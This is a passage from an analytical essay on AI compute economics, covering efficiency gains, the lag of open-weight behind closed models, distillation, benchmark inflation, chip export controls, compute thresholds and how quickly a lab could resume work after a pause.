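Anson Ho, the first author of both studies by Ho and colleagues, now guesses that the rate is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he attributes much of the improvement to better data. This is a problem for the $20 million example, because leading companies spend billions on data. The cost of the whole project falls more slowly than the cost of its compute if a newcomer has to buy equally good data, but it may fall faster if the newcomer can get the data from a stronger model.

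### Keeping up with a moving frontier

Efficiency gains alone do not help a newcomer match the frontier, because the leaders use them too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. Training Trinity Large took about 1.3×10^24 FLOP.

SpaceXAI's cluster of 220,000 GB300s has about a hundred times as many chips as Arcee rented. Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX for computing capacity is more than 60 times the $20 million cost of Arcee's entire effort.

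A simple model shows what such a gap should mean in time. If compute grows 5 times a year and efficiency improves 3 to 6 times, the two together raise the frontier's effective compute 15 to 30 times a year. A developer with the same methods but a tenth of the compute would then trail by:

ln(10) ÷ ln(30) ≈ 0.68 years, or 8 months

ln(10) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.85 years, or 10 months

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, as measured by its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier version of the analysis found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a similar lag using Artificial Analysis' index, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched a closed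 model released 3.4 months earlier.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show that such a lag is a poor measure of infrastructure. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 and was trained with about 5.8×10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6×10^25 FLOP, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. If that estimate is right, Moonshot came close to GPT-5's score with less than a tenth of the compute.

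A short lag also measures only the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. These two times can differ a lot. Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4, regardless of how far behind its models seemed when GPT-4 came out.

### How distillation and benchmarks shorten the lag

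Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else has paid for. A weaker "student" model only has to learn to imitate the good answers that a stronger "teacher" model already produces. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The student could not have existed without the larger training run, so counting only the student's compute would understate what the capability required by a factor of more than 30.

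Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI companies, argues that distillation closes the expensive last part of the gap between a strong base model and a near-frontier one, and that every American advance gives Chinese developers a new model to distill from. It adds that Chinese developers have excellent researchers and strong base models, so distillation explains only part of their success. That fits DeepSeek-V3 and MiMo, whose developers did a great deal of original engineering.

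Distillation has limits as a route to the frontier. A group can only distill from a teacher model that already exists, so it arrives later, and the teacher's owner can restrict access. The student can surpass its teacher if the group adds its own reinforcement learning, but that requires another large set of systems.

Training for benchmarks also shortens the measured lag. Developers know which tests customers and journalists look at and can train on similar tasks, so scores rise faster than the model's ability to do unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. If that held for Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag would become nearly eight months, close to what the simple model predicts for a developer with a tenth of the compute. The match may be a coincidence,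 and outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly, which could make those models' private test results worse than they should be.

Lags in particular skills are also longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts that estimate with the release, ten weeks later, of a Moonshot model that rivalled the leaders on key benchmarks. The October measurement suggests that the low end of Amodei's range was about right for cyber, even after that release.

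The lag between releases can also overstate the difference between companies, because it doesn't account for either company's unreleased models. A developer that publishes some models may keep a better one private.

### Counting the groups that can train frontier models

A forecast of how many groups can train "frontier models" needs to say whether it means today's frontier or the frontier at the time. The two numbers can move in opposite directions. If training compute keeps growing 5 times a year and compute per dollar 1.5 times, the price of a frontier run rises about 3.3 times a year:

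$500 million → $1.7 billion after one year → $5.6 billion after two

Suppose 20 groups could raise the $500 million needed for a frontier run today, but only four could raise the $5.6 billion needed in two years. The number of groups at the frontier would fall from 20 to four. Over the same two years, if the cost of reproducing a given result fell sixfold each year, a group with $20 million would become able to reproduce the results of today's $500 million run.

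More groups could also keep up with the frontier. If investors stop paying for larger training runs, or the next gains come mainly from reinforcement learning and data, the price of frontier training will rise more slowly. Mertens and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing at its past rate.

The four-month lag may also be a poor guide to new entrants, because it describes the best open model from many developers, most of which had trained large models for years. Trinity Large is a better guide to how a small newcomer would perform, and its score on Artificial Analysis' index was about a quarter of the leading open model's.

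### Chip controls and training thresholds

Limiting access to chips does more to keep a rival from the frontier than to keep it from reproducing older capabilities. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year, so a group whose compute is cut to a tenth can still reproduce that capability after a delay. The delay in years is ln(10)/ln(r), where r is the factor by which the required compute falls each year. It is 2.1 years if r is 3, 1.3 years if r is 6, and about 7 months if r is 60. At the frontier, the disadvantage lasts as long as the controls do, unless the group finds better methods or a stronger model whose outputs it can train on.

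The type of export control also matters. DeepSeek trained efficiently on the export version of the H100, which has slower links between chips. This suggests that a skilled team can work around slower links much more easily than a shortage of chips. Supporters of controls can reply that the workaround took unusual skill and that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers remains large. Critics can point to the short lag between American and Chinese models and question how much the compute gap has achieved.

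Rules that apply only to training runs above a compute threshold have a similar weakness. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that regulators will have to keep lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. Eventually a dangerous model might need only a small cluster that nobody monitors. If training becomes 3 times more efficient each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 10^25 in about two years to cover the same capability. The lower threshold would also cover many more harmless models.

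This is less alarming if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the requirement falls more slowly for small runs than the headline rates imply. Running a model also takes chips, so controls might still limit how widely a group could use a model after it had become cheap to train. MIRI's researcher considers this a weak safeguard and cites a study in which language models developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. One commenter replied that running costs still matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

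### Starting late, or starting again

A state that wants its own model can buy chips, but how soon it has a model depends on whether it already has an experienced team and a working cluster. SK Telecom's experienced team needed about four months for its first contest model, while Microsoft's new unit took 17 months to show its first large one. A government starting without a team or cluster would probably need closer to 17 months than four. It could go faster by hiring a team and renting machines, as Mistral did, if it accepted a small first model.

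Secrecy would probably slow the project down, because it would have to either do without outside suppliers like those that helped Arcee and Imbue or tell them about the work.

Restarting after a pause should be quicker than starting from nothing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a scenario in which a laboratory's compute doubles every six months and half of it goes into improving its models. If the laboratory starts a year late, its compute has quadrupled, so it can do the same research with one-eighth of its compute. This is a stylised model, and it assumes that the laboratory keeps adding chips while it waits. If the laboratory also stops buying chips during the pause, the research still takes half its compute, minus any savings from methods that others develop in the meantime.

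The model also leaves out the condition of the stack. Engineers may take other jobs during a long pause, taking some of their knowledge of the cluster with them. New chips would need new software, and new machines tend to fail most often in their first weeks. A laboratory could avoid much of this by keeping a small team and continuing to run its cluster for customers.

That would also make a pause harder to verify. In the scenario, a laboratory that has waited a year could resume its old research at full speed on one-eighth of its chips and keep the rest on permitted work. Inspectors who checked only whether the cluster was running would not notice.
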